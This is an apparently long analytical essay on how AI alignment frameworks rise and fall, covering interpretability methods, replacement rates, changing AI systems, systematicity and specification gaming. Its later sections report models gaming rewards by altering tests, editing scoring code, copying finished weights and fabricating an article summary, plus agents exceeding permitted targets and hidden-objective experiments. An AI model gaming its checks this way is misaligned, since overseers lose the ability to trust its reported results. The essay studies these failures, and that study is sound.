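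The alignment researchers mostly try to explain ordinary models. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI studied an image-recognition network neuron by neuron. They found a neuron that detects cars by combining the outputs of neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels, with windows expected higher in the image and wheels lower. They called such a group of connected neurons a circuit, and hoped people could eventually understand a whole network this way.

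Two years later, Kevin Wang and colleagues devoted a whole research project to tracing the circuit behind one narrow skill in a small early language model, GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model answers "Mary". The team attributed this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words.

Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. One in Olah's image network responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. This is probably because networks represent more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature its own direction across several neurons. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers showed that a small network can fit five features into two dimensions, arranged like the points of a pentagon, if the features rarely occur together. A researcher who looks at one neuron at a time therefore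 sees a mixture of features.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the mixture. It turns the model's activations x (the outputs of its neurons) into a much longer list of features f₁, f₂ and so on, and then uses the list to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so only a few are active at any time. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

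In 2023 Anthropic used this method to extract more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons, many of which had a clear meaning, such as DNA sequences or legal language. A year later, it extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. When researchers forced a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to be highly active, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer, which was good evidence that the feature affected behaviour.

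It was less clear how much the features left out. When OpenAI ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, its performance dropped to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Researchers also couldn't check whether the features were the right ones, because nobody knows the true list.

### DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore tested the method on a practical task, recognising when a user's request has a harmful purpose. They compared it with a much simpler tool, a linear probe, which weights and adds up its inputs as a perceptron does. They trained some probes on the model's activations and others on features from a sparse autoencoder, then tested both on requests unlike the training examples, including attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safety training.

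They reported the results in March 2025:

- Ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests.
- No single feature could separate harmful from harmless requests, even in the training data.
- Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Training the sparse autoencoder on conversations closed about half the gap.

Probes trained on the reconstructed activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the sparse autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets. Sparse autoencoders sometimes did better, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. DeepMind's team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

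The tests were fair, but they favoured probes, which researchers can train only if they already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders were promising mainly because they might reveal things nobody had thought to look for, and the team did find them useful for spotting flaws in datasets. Anthropic tested that kind of use in the same month by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders and other methods. The fourth failed, but it had access to neither the model's internals nor the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed.

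Later in 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team would no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead, they would start from a specific safety problem, use the simplest method that might solve it, and measure progress on a test task. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work full-time on this approach.

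The field as a whole did not follow DeepMind in 2025. The 2025 survey lists 44 outputs on sparse autoencoders and similar methods, more than for any other interpretability agenda, and only three on pragmatic interpretability. Some of the 44 must predate DeepMind's announcement, since the survey year began in November 2024. But the negative results had not persuaded everyone by the end of 2025. They showed that a simpler tool was better at one kind of task, but did not settle whether anyone can reverse-engineer a large network.

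### Research programmes or successive theories?

One could object that none of this is theory turnover. Newton's mechanics and Einstein's make incompatible claims about the same motions, whereas a person can work on debate without denying anything in agent foundations. The frameworks are also meant for different situations, so researchers can take up a new one without concluding that the old one doesn't work. The 2024 survey, for example, sorts agendas by whether they assume that alignment will be easy, hard or extremely hard.

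The surveys partly support this objection. A compiler of the 2023 survey wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. But researchers had proposed agent foundations, learning values from behaviour, training on feedback, and debate by 2018, and all four still had entries in 2025. Staff and attention moved between agendas much more than the list of agendas changed.

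However, some of the frameworks contradict each other. Training on feedback is sufficient only if training doesn't give models goals of their own, and the framework of learned goals starts from the possibility that it does. If models do learn their own goals, that will be a problem for training on feedback no matter how many people work on the method. Frameworks also compete for money and researchers. The 2024 survey describes a turn towards limiting harm "instead of alignment". One reader took this to mean that researchers were giving up on alignment. Another replied that limiting harm gives alignment research more time. Each description probably fits some of the people involved.

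In Kuhn's account of eighteenth-century electricity, several schools also worked at once, and their theories could still fail. The objection is a good reason to count fewer replacements, but it doesn't make the current list more likely to be complete, since eight programmes can all lack the right answer.

The reasons for each change are often hard to establish. According to the 2023 survey, alignment researchers have no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". They also rarely check each other's claims. In Navaie's pilot study of ten papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is small enough that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28 percent, and one person coded all ten papers. If independent checks are rare, frameworks are more likely to fade than to fail a test, much as Meehl described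 in psychology.

### Counting the changes

Under the low reading, a change counts only if most of the field stopped relying on a framework's central idea and adopted another answer to the same question. Under the high reading, a large shift of effort within one branch of the field, or from one aim to another, also counts.

| Change | Date for judging | Counted in | Broad approach | Worked-out method |
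|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying goals to learning values from behaviour | 2005 | Both readings | Known rival | Unconceived (doubtful) |
| Learning values from behaviour to training on feedback | 2016 | High only | Known rival | Known rival |
| Circuits to sparse autoencoders | 2020 | High only | Known rival | Known rival (doubtful) |
| Sparse autoencoders to pragmatic interpretability | 2023 | High only | Known rival | Known rival |
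| Aligning systems to limiting their harm | 2015 | High only | Known rival | Unconceived |

The clearest replacement is the move away from specifying goals, because few researchers now expect anyone to write down a safe goal for an AI to maximise. In 1998 Russell had proposed learning goals from behaviour, so this approach was a known rival in 2005. The two-player game came later, but its main component, inverse reinforcement learning, already existed.

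The move to training on feedback may be only a revision. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, puts inverse reinforcement learning, training on human feedback and constitutional AI under one heading. Several groups had also published methods for learning from human comparisons by 2012.

The interpretability methods existed before alignment researchers used them. Neuroscientists described sparse coding in 1996, and probes of neural networks date from 2016. Vinge discussed confining a dangerous AI even earlier, in 1993, but current methods for limiting harm came thirty years later.

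The table omits amplification and the mathematics of idealized agents because both faded without a clear successor. It also omits learned goals, which researchers added to the list of problems without dropping anything. New kinds of AI helped cause several of the changes that do count, so the high reading may include some replacements that happened because the object of study changed.

The low reading gives one replacement in the 26 years since 2000, or about 0.04 per year, and the high reading gives five, or 0.19 per year. The chance of another replacement within ten years is 32 percent at the low rate and 85 percent at the high rate. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear what should count as a replacement.

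The choice of reading matters less for missing theories. The table gives the estimated probability that a successor is unconceived, using the same flat prior, for alignment alone and with the other five fields added (none of 11 broad successors were unconceived, and six of 12 worked-out ones were).

| | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|
| Broad approach, alignment alone | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Broad approach, all six fields | 0.07 | 0.06 |
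| Worked-out method, alignment alone | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Worked-out method, all six fields | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The figures for alignment alone depend heavily on the prior, because they come from only one or five cases.

Leaving out additions may also make the old lists look more complete than they were. In 2005, nobody seems to have described learned goals as a separate alignment problem, though many researchers now consider them one of the most important. A plan that solved every problem on the 2005 list could still have failed because of learned goals. Counting them as an unconceived successor would raise the high-reading estimate for broad approaches across all six fields from 0.06 to 0.11.

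## When the AI systems change rather than the theory failing

AI systems have changed a great deal since alignment research began, so a framework that correctly described the leading systems of 2016 may not fit those of 2026, even if nobody made a mistake. By contrast, the fruit flies that Morgan bred in 1910 inherited eye colour the same way fruit flies do now, so a theory that was wrong about them then is still wrong.

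To tell whether a theory was wrong or the systems it described have changed, we can ask whether it was true of the old systems. A correct theory of how a game-playing program from 2016 learned would still be true of that program if someone ran it again today, even if newer systems learn differently. The theory that genes are made of protein, by contrast, was already false of flies in 1940.

### Made things and moving targets

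Herbert Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, explains why theories of made things are less secure than theories of natural ones. Natural things follow from natural laws, but an artefact also depends on what people want, and people build different things when their goals change. Sometimes they have to build a system before they can understand it. Engineers who designed early time-sharing computers, which served many users at once, had only fragments of theory. Most of their performance predictions were badly wrong, and they made progress by building the systems and watching what happened.

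Simon also gives a reason to expect some theories of artefacts to last. If a system is well adapted to its goal, we can often predict its behaviour from the goal and its surroundings while knowing little about how it works inside. An economist can predict how a profit-maximising firm will change its prices after a new sales tax without knowing how its managers make decisions. The mathematics of idealized agents relies on the same kind of prediction. If an AI competently pursues a goal that a shutdown would frustrate, it has a reason to resist, whether or not it is a neural network. But these predictions are only as reliable as the system is well adapted. Drivers can treat a bridge as a flat surface until it is overloaded, and then its materials matter. Current AI systems pursue goals imperfectly, so predicting their behaviour also depends on the details of their design and training.

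The philosopher Ian Hacking described objects that change because people study them. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. Their first patients had two or three personalities each. But patients tended to develop the symptoms their doctors expected, and therapists encouraged them to find more personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists had added the larger number to the standard symptoms. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) calls such patients "moving targets" and the feedback a looping effect. Laimann's *Capricious Kinds* explains that, on Hacking's account, people can change so much that the original classification becomes obsolete.

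Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, objects that feedback often leaves the classification unchanged. An HIV diagnosis changes a patient's life, but doctors don't have to redefine HIV. Tsou also discusses things that can't know how people classify them, such as cannabis. After governments banned it, growers secretly bred much stronger plants, and botanists now disagree about whether it is one species or several. AI is more like cannabis than like Hacking's patients here, because developers learn about a model's faults and build the next one differently.

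AI may also have a loop closer to Hacking's, because language models learn from text that includes predictions about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different selections of text, then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of invented situations. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered the rate to 31 percent, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the ordinary text lowered it to 9 percent. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51 percent, but only in the kinds of situation those documents covered.

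So alignment researchers might make misbehaviour more likely by publishing predictions of it. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the models were small and the questions were multiple-choice. After further training of the kind companies use, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaviour also behaved better than the ordinary one, but the benefit of the good examples survived that training.

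### Which assumptions came and went

In the mid-2010s, the most impressive AI systems were agents that learned to play games, largely by trial and error. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, received a reward for winning and adjusted itself to win more often. Such agents fitted the assumption that an AI maximises a reward, and some showed what happens when the reward is badly chosen. OpenAI researchers trained one on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles hitting the same few targets and never finished the race. The agents had almost no information about people, so it made sense to ask how an AI could learn what people want from scratch. No leading system fitted the assumption that an AI can reason about its own design.

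Pretrained language models became the leading AI systems around 2020. They had learned to predict text, much of it about what people want, so someone who asked for a cake recipe didn't have to add that the cake mustn't be poisonous. The assumption that an AI starts out ignorant of human wishes no longer applied, although an AI can know what people want without acting on it. The assumption that an AI pursues one goal over a long period no longer applied either, because the early models wrote an answer and stopped. But they could answer questions on almost any subject, which made it more important to know how people can supervise answers they can't check.

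Since about 2024, developers have turned language models into agents that use tools such as web browsers and can work for hours without help. They train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the game agents, on tasks whose results a computer can check. This makes the problem with the boat race relevant again, because an agent rewarded when its code passes a test can sometimes earn the reward by tampering with the test. AI that improves AI is also no longer just a thought experiment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted study in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, claimed that AI might have doubled the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

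Even within one kind of system, a finding can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, described a test of whether an agent given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the targets it is permitted to work on. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* called mission creep common in the new model. OpenAI's test of its own model and a blogger's impression are not comparable measurements, but neither would be a safe basis for predicting the next model's behaviour.

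An assumption that doesn't apply to current AI systems can become relevant again, as the one about rewards did. Anyone who had rejected it as refuted in 2021 would have had to reinstate it within a few years. Using the same name for different systems makes such mistakes easier. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, a 2024 analysis of conference papers, found that researchers kept the term "language model" while replacing the models it referred to at shorter and shorter intervals. Two papers that seem to contradict each other about language models may therefore both be right, because they describe different systems.

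### How fast the systems are changing

METR publishes the best-known measure of the pace. It estimates each model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method:

1. People do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
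2. Each model attempts every task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

The 50 percent horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which a model's estimated success rate is one half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series of horizon estimates in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relies on another outlet's report, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, so the limit would have been around four hours a year earlier.

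These figures are for tasks with a clear right answer. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are much shorter for real research work, citing OpenAI's internal data, where the horizon at 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Changes in the systems also make the series harder to maintain. When METR (2026) revised its method in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and the oldest needed different software to use tools.

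A longer horizon doesn't by itself make a framework obsolete, because an agent that can work for forty hours may have the same design as one that can work for four. The series measures how quickly abilities grow, so we have to check separately whether a framework's assumptions still hold.

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked the use of 62 language models as research tools across more than 108,000 papers. Models released in 2019 reached their peak use after about 4 years, and those released in 2023 after about 1.5. The time a model stayed above half its peak use fell by 23 percent with each later release year. At that rate, a model released four years after another stays above half its peak for about a third as long. Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising, which could make recent models look more short-lived than they are, but the result held when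 she set different minimum ages for the models. The study concerns scientists' use of models as tools, so it is only indirect evidence about how long a theory of the models stays relevant.

### Splitting the replacement rate by cause

If each replacement has one main cause, the yearly rate is a sum:

total rate = error + object change + loss of interest

Suppose, for illustration, that the total turnover rate is 0.1 per year, which gives a framework a 37 percent chance of lasting ten years. If half of that rate comes from changes in the AI systems and half from errors in the theory, the chance of surviving error alone is e^(−0.05 × 10), or 61 percent. Treating the 37 percent as a measure of the theories' quality would therefore be too pessimistic.

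On the high reading, alignment's own frameworks were replaced five times in 26 years, or 0.19 times per year. New kinds of AI arguably caused two of those replacements. Training on feedback became standard because it suited language models, and interest in limiting harm grew as AI systems became more capable. Without those two, the chance of another replacement within ten years falls from 85 to 68 percent. On the low reading, the chance stays at 32 percent, because new kinds of AI didn't cause the only replacement, the move away from specifying goals. Researchers gave up on specifying goals because they couldn't write down a safe goal for any AI.

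The split has a weakness because rapid change can hide errors. A doctor tracking heart disease among her patients will see few cases if most patients move away after a year. Similarly, if refuting a framework takes five years and the systems change every three, researchers will replace the framework before they learn it was wrong. A low measured error rate in a fast-changing field may only mean that researchers didn't have time to find the errors.

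The rates may also change over time. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate for Anthropic as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace of progress. If the part of the illustrative rate that comes from changes in the AI systems doubled to 0.1 while the part from error stayed at 0.05, a framework would have a 22 percent chance of lasting ten years.

### Whether the cause matters

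One could object that all this judges alignment frameworks too leniently, because people want alignment research to make future systems safe. A developer about to train a new model needs a framework that will hold for that model. If it doesn't, it has failed for her purpose, even if it was right about the last model.

Many frameworks also came with a forecast. Early alignment researchers argued that a perfect maximiser would be dangerous, and they also expected advanced AI to resemble one. If it doesn't, the forecast was false, even if the theory of maximisers was true. A framework meant for future AI has to be right about which systems people will build, and calling this an object change would excuse a mistake about that.

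The objection is correct about what developers need, but the causes are still different. Theories turn out to be wrong at one rate and stop applying to new systems at another. Suppose the illustrative 0.1 consists of 0.03 for error, 0.05 for changes in the systems and 0.02 for loss of interest.

| Question | Causes that count | Yearly rate | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will researchers find the framework wrong? | Error | 0.03 | 74% |
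| Will it still hold for the leading systems? | Error and object change | 0.08 | 45% |
| Will people still be working on it? | All three | 0.10 | 37% |

A developer planning for future models should use the 45 percent figure. Someone judging how good alignment researchers are at building theories should use the 74 percent figure, though it is not the probability that the framework is true.

Changes in AI systems also affect the probability that the right framework is missing, once we ask about systems that don't exist yet. Nobody in 2012 seems to have expected in-context learning, and the next kind of AI may need ideas that nobody will have until they see it. Researchers were fairly lucky in the last two changes, because they had published methods for training on feedback before language models took the lead and had discussed badly chosen rewards long before the current agents. Neither change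 needed a broad approach that nobody had thought of, so a flat prior gives a probability of 1/4 that the next one will. With only two cases, a different prior could give a very different figure.

Developers can design AI systems to suit their theories, an advantage geneticists did not have with chromosomes. For instance, monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if people can follow that reasoning. A developer who relies on such monitoring can refuse to use training methods that make the reasoning unreadable, though this may reduce performance. Competition makes refusing harder, and companies that have not agreed to avoid these methods can still use them.

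Researchers can also study something that outlasts individual models. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, a 2024 review of language models in cognitive science, asks whether findings about a model become obsolete when its developer updates it a few months later. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends studying the training process, because an account of how training works can apply to every model it produces. Such an account would help with new models trained the same way, but less after a change in training method, such as the move from predicting text to reinforcement learning on long tasks. The level of detail also affects how long a finding lasts. *Position* cites research on circuits in language models, which found that the general mechanisms were consistent across model sizes and stages of training but the specific neurons were not.

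## Problems that outlive the theories about them

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried that a machine might achieve exactly the goal people gave it and ruin them in the process. Alignment researchers have changed frameworks several times since 2000 and still have the same worry. A problem that lasts this long may be a safer basis for research than any theory about it, though this one may have lasted only because its description is loose enough to fit almost anything.

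### Science as problem solving

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that science aims to solve problems. According to *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, a critic's commentary on the book, Laudan recognised two basic types. Empirical problems concern the world, such as why children resemble their parents. Conceptual problems concern the theories themselves, such as a contradiction between two of them. Laudan thought we should judge a theory by how many problems it solves and how important they are.

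On this view a theory can solve a problem without being true, so we can compare frameworks before anyone knows which is right. That would be useful in a young field, but it only works if people agree on which problems matter most. Alignment researchers who expect AI to deceive its supervisors will rate the frameworks differently from those who don't.

Counting solved problems is also difficult because a new paradigm may lose some of the old one's solutions. In Kuhn's example, eighteenth-century chemists thought that metals resemble each other because they all contain phlogiston, a substance believed to escape when things burn. After Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning substances combine with oxygen instead, chemists gave up phlogiston, and with it their explanation of why metals are alike. They had no good replacement until the twentieth century, when physicists worked out how atoms in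 metals share electrons.

Other problems should disappear along with the theories behind them. *Kuhn on Paradigm Shifts*, a set of lecture notes, mentions the attempt to measure the Earth's speed through the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Once physicists accepted special relativity, they had no reason to believe there was such a speed.

Alignment may have a loss of the first kind. The two-player game between a human and a robot explained why a robot unsure of what its user wants would accept correction. Training on feedback can reward a model for accepting correction, but it doesn't explain why the model should keep accepting it in new situations.

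### Questions, phenomena and proofs

A question, a phenomenon or a formal result can survive a change of theory. The question of how parents pass on their traits lasted from Darwin to Watson and Crick. A question survives as long as people want an answer, so its survival doesn't show much.

A phenomenon is an effect that researchers can reproduce whatever theory they hold, and any new theory has to account for it. For example, deep networks can fit random labels.

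A formal result is a proof that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. No experiment can refute it, but it can stop being relevant. Minsky and Papert's proof about perceptrons is still correct, though it doesn't apply to networks with more layers.

### Systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't explain why thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", but a tourist with a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning to say that it's raining. Symbolic theories explain the difference easily. If a speaker builds sentences out of parts, the same parts and rules give her both sentences about John and the girl.

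Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" with six active units. Four stand for John and Bill as acting and Mary and Sally as acted on, and two stand for loving and hating. "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally" activates the same six units, so the network represents both sentences identically. A separate unit for John-as-hater-of-Mary would help, but then the network would need roughly as many units as a language has sentences.

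Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, as a computer chip can. *Systematicity redux* explains that this leaves supporters of networks with a dilemma. A network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing symbols isn't an alternative to them. Researchers proposed many networks in response, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

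In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed to have met the challenge of systematicity with a small transformer. They trained it on many invented languages, each with four words for coloured discs and three words for rules. In one language, "dax" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat three times", so "dax blicket" means three red discs. The network is given a few such examples, along with "kiki" on its own, meaning a green disc, and then has to interpret "kiki blicket" as three green discs. Lake and Baroni reported that their best version was perfectly systematic.

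In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the same network on 100 new strings. They kept Lake and Baroni's rules and examples, and tried each string with every pairing of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24 and always wrong on 25. One string differed from a successful one only in the first colour, but the network got it right just 46 percent of the time, or 70 percent if we also accept another way of grouping the words. Its accuracy was 62 percent when the new colour was green and 16 percent when it was yellow, although the colour should make no difference.

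The network also failed to learn rules slightly outside its training. It was trained on rules that output two to eight discs, and it couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained another copy without rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat a disc four times.

These results refute the claim that this network is perfectly systematic, but they don't show that all networks have the same fault. Goodale and Mascarenhas also didn't test people on the new strings. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that people are imperfectly systematic too, and argues that networks are getting better at combining familiar parts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that networks still don't combine them as people do. Nobody who uses a current chatbot would expect it to understand "John loves the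 girl" but not "the girl loves John", so networks no longer fail on the original example.

However, Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation, and a network's good behaviour doesn't provide one. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, which a network could handle perfectly by storing a list of them. The list wouldn't explain why everyone who knows one of the sentences knows all four.

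### Specification gaming

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as behavior that a model's developers or users didn't intend and that scores highly on the measure used to evaluate the model. Many researchers call this reward hacking, especially when the model tampers with the scoring.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, wrote about machines that learned to play checkers well enough to beat their programmers. He expected armies would one day use such machines to decide when to launch missiles. The machines would have to learn from war games, because real wars would be too destructive to provide enough data. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win under those rules and sacrifice the country. He concluded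 that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

The boat-racing agent that circled the same targets in a video game did what Wiener had feared. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues reduced that race to a small grid. The agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score measures its progress around the track. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grid into text and trained language models on the visible points. Before training, the models did badly on both scores. Afterwards, a model with 7 billion parameters collected about 22 points by stepping on and off a single arrow tile, and its hidden score was near 0 out of about 50. A larger model that completed laps without this training collected about 24 points, so the visible score hardly distinguishes completing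 laps from exploiting one tile.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported the same behaviour in ordinary programming tasks. METR wanted to measure ability and had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on, but models still altered tests, changed scoring code and looked for stored answers. In one group of research tasks, METR counted reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs.

One of those tasks asks the model to speed up a program that trains a neural network, while keeping the final weights almost the same. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* explains that the scorer times the program and compares its weights with those from the original. A model can therefore score well by making the program copy the finished weights instead of training the network.

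METR found cheating in all 21 runs of this task. In a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, OpenAI's model o3 cheated in all ten runs. Telling it not to copy the weights made no difference, but warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number to three in ten.

| Case | What people wanted | What earned points | What the machine did |
|---|---|---|---|
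| War machine (imagined, 1960) | A safe country | Winning the war game | Won on points and lost the country |
| Boat race on a grid (2017, rerun 2026) | Laps of the track | Entering arrow tiles | Stepped on and off one tile |
| Training program (2025) | Faster training | Short running time and matching weights | Copied the finished weights |

All three cases have the same structure, although the machines differ greatly.

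Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found gaming outside programming. They built eight settings, five of which involved no code, and every leading model they tested gamed most of them at least some of the time. In the data-entry setting, one of the model's source files is blank. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format of each answer, and made up a summary of the missing article. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning, and found that the training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent. This suggests that a method for making models more capable also makes the problem worse.

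### What persistence shows

A problem that existed only because of one framework should disappear along with it, as the problem of measuring the Earth's speed through the ether did. Suppose we start at even odds on whether specification gaming is a real problem or an artifact of early ideas about AI. Suppose also that a real problem has a 90 percent chance of turning up in each new kind of system, and an artifact has a 20 percent chance. The probability that specification gaming is real then rises to 82 percent after it turns up in one new kind of system, and to 95 percent after it turns up in two.

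The calculation treats the two appearances as independent, which overstates the evidence when researchers go looking for a problem they have read about. Çağatan and Zhao chose a grid that Leike and colleagues had designed to expose the problem. METR's results are better evidence because METR was trying to prevent cheating.

The fact that a problem has outlived several theories doesn't support any current solution to it. A disease that doctors have recognised for centuries is real, but today's drug for it may not work. Inferring goals from behaviour and training on feedback were both meant partly to fix badly specified goals, but models still game their specifications.

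Repeated failure to solve a problem may even count against the whole list of known frameworks. Suppose these frameworks have a combined probability of 60 percent, and the catch-all, the possibility that the right framework is not on the list, has 40 percent. Suppose also that the right framework would have had a 50 percent chance of solving the problem by now if it were on the list, and that the problem would certainly be unsolved if it were not. The lack of a solution then raises the catch-all to 57 percent. If the problem is so hard that even the right framework would have had only a 10 percent chance by now, the catch-all rises only to 43 percent.

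There may also be no complete solution. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues that almost no proxy, or stand-in for the real goal, is "unhackable". A proxy is unhackable if doing better on it can never mean doing worse on the real goal. When an agent may use any strategy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it and the goal rank all strategies identically or one of them ranks them all equally. The proof shows that a harmful way to raise the score almost always exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

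This formal result will hold under any new framework that still describes AI as maximising a reward. It also suggests that researchers should aim to make gaming rare rather than impossible. If some gaming persists, that would not by itself mean they need a new theory.

### Telling a lasting problem from a vague one

The statement "AI sometimes does things people don't want" will be true for as long as people build AI. It covers crashes, wrong answers and deliberate deception, so we can't learn anything about any of these problems from the fact that it stays true.

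To tell whether a problem has lasted, we can write down a description of it before looking at new systems. People who favour different frameworks should then agree on which of those systems have the problem, and it should be possible for a system not to have it. If every result would count as another instance, the problem has persisted only because of how it was worded.

Lake and Baroni's task meets this standard, since anyone can check the network's answers and it got some strings right every time. Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation does not meet it yet, because a critic can say that a network that fails proves them right and that one that succeeds only implements symbols. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations, which researchers could look for inside a network. Until researchers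 agree on what would count as finding them, the explanatory problem's persistence is weak evidence that networks lack something.

Specification gaming does better, because the definition requires a high score as well as unintended behaviour. That requirement excludes one of Çağatan and Zhao's main examples, in which GPT-5-mini, without any training on the reward, also got stuck stepping on and off one tile. It collected only about 9 points, far fewer than the model that completed laps, so it was playing badly rather than gaming the score.

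The weak part of the definition is the word "unintended". Çağatan and Zhao's prompts didn't mention laps, so the goal may have been unclear to a model. When they told another model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half the maximum, so confusion about the goal explained much of its poor result but not all. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, the prompt states that a particular wrong answer will earn the most points, so a model could reasonably treat choosing it as following instructions. The training program is a clearer case, because o3 kept copying the weights after the instructions ruled it out.

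## How access to decisive experiments settles disputes

Researchers still disagree about how to prevent behaviour such as a model collecting points by stepping on and off one tile, even though the behaviour is easy to observe. How long such a dispute lasts depends largely on the tests available. A decisive experiment is a feasible test whose result is much more probable under one theory than under its rivals.

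### How much one result is worth

Suppose theory A gives a result a probability of 0.9 and theory B gives it 0.09. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.09, or 10, and observing the result multiplies the odds of A against B by this ratio. Even odds become 10 to 1 after one such result and 100 to 1 after a second, independent one. Passing 99 to 1 therefore takes two results with a ratio of 10, compared with twelve if the ratio is 1.5.

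In practice weak tests are worse than this, because they often favour the wrong theory. Suppose each study has a 60 percent chance of favouring the true theory and a 40 percent chance of favouring its rival, a ratio of 1.5. The true theory then needs twelve more favourable studies than unfavourable ones, which takes about 60 studies on average. With a ratio of 10, studies favour the true theory 10 times in 11, and two or three are usually enough.

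### Better thinking or better equipment

Some fields seem to produce decisive experiments much more often than others. In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964), a biophysicist, attributed this to a habit of listing the possible explanations, designing an experiment that will rule out at least one of them whatever the result, and repeating the process with those that remain. He thought this habit explained why molecular biology and particle physics were advancing so quickly.

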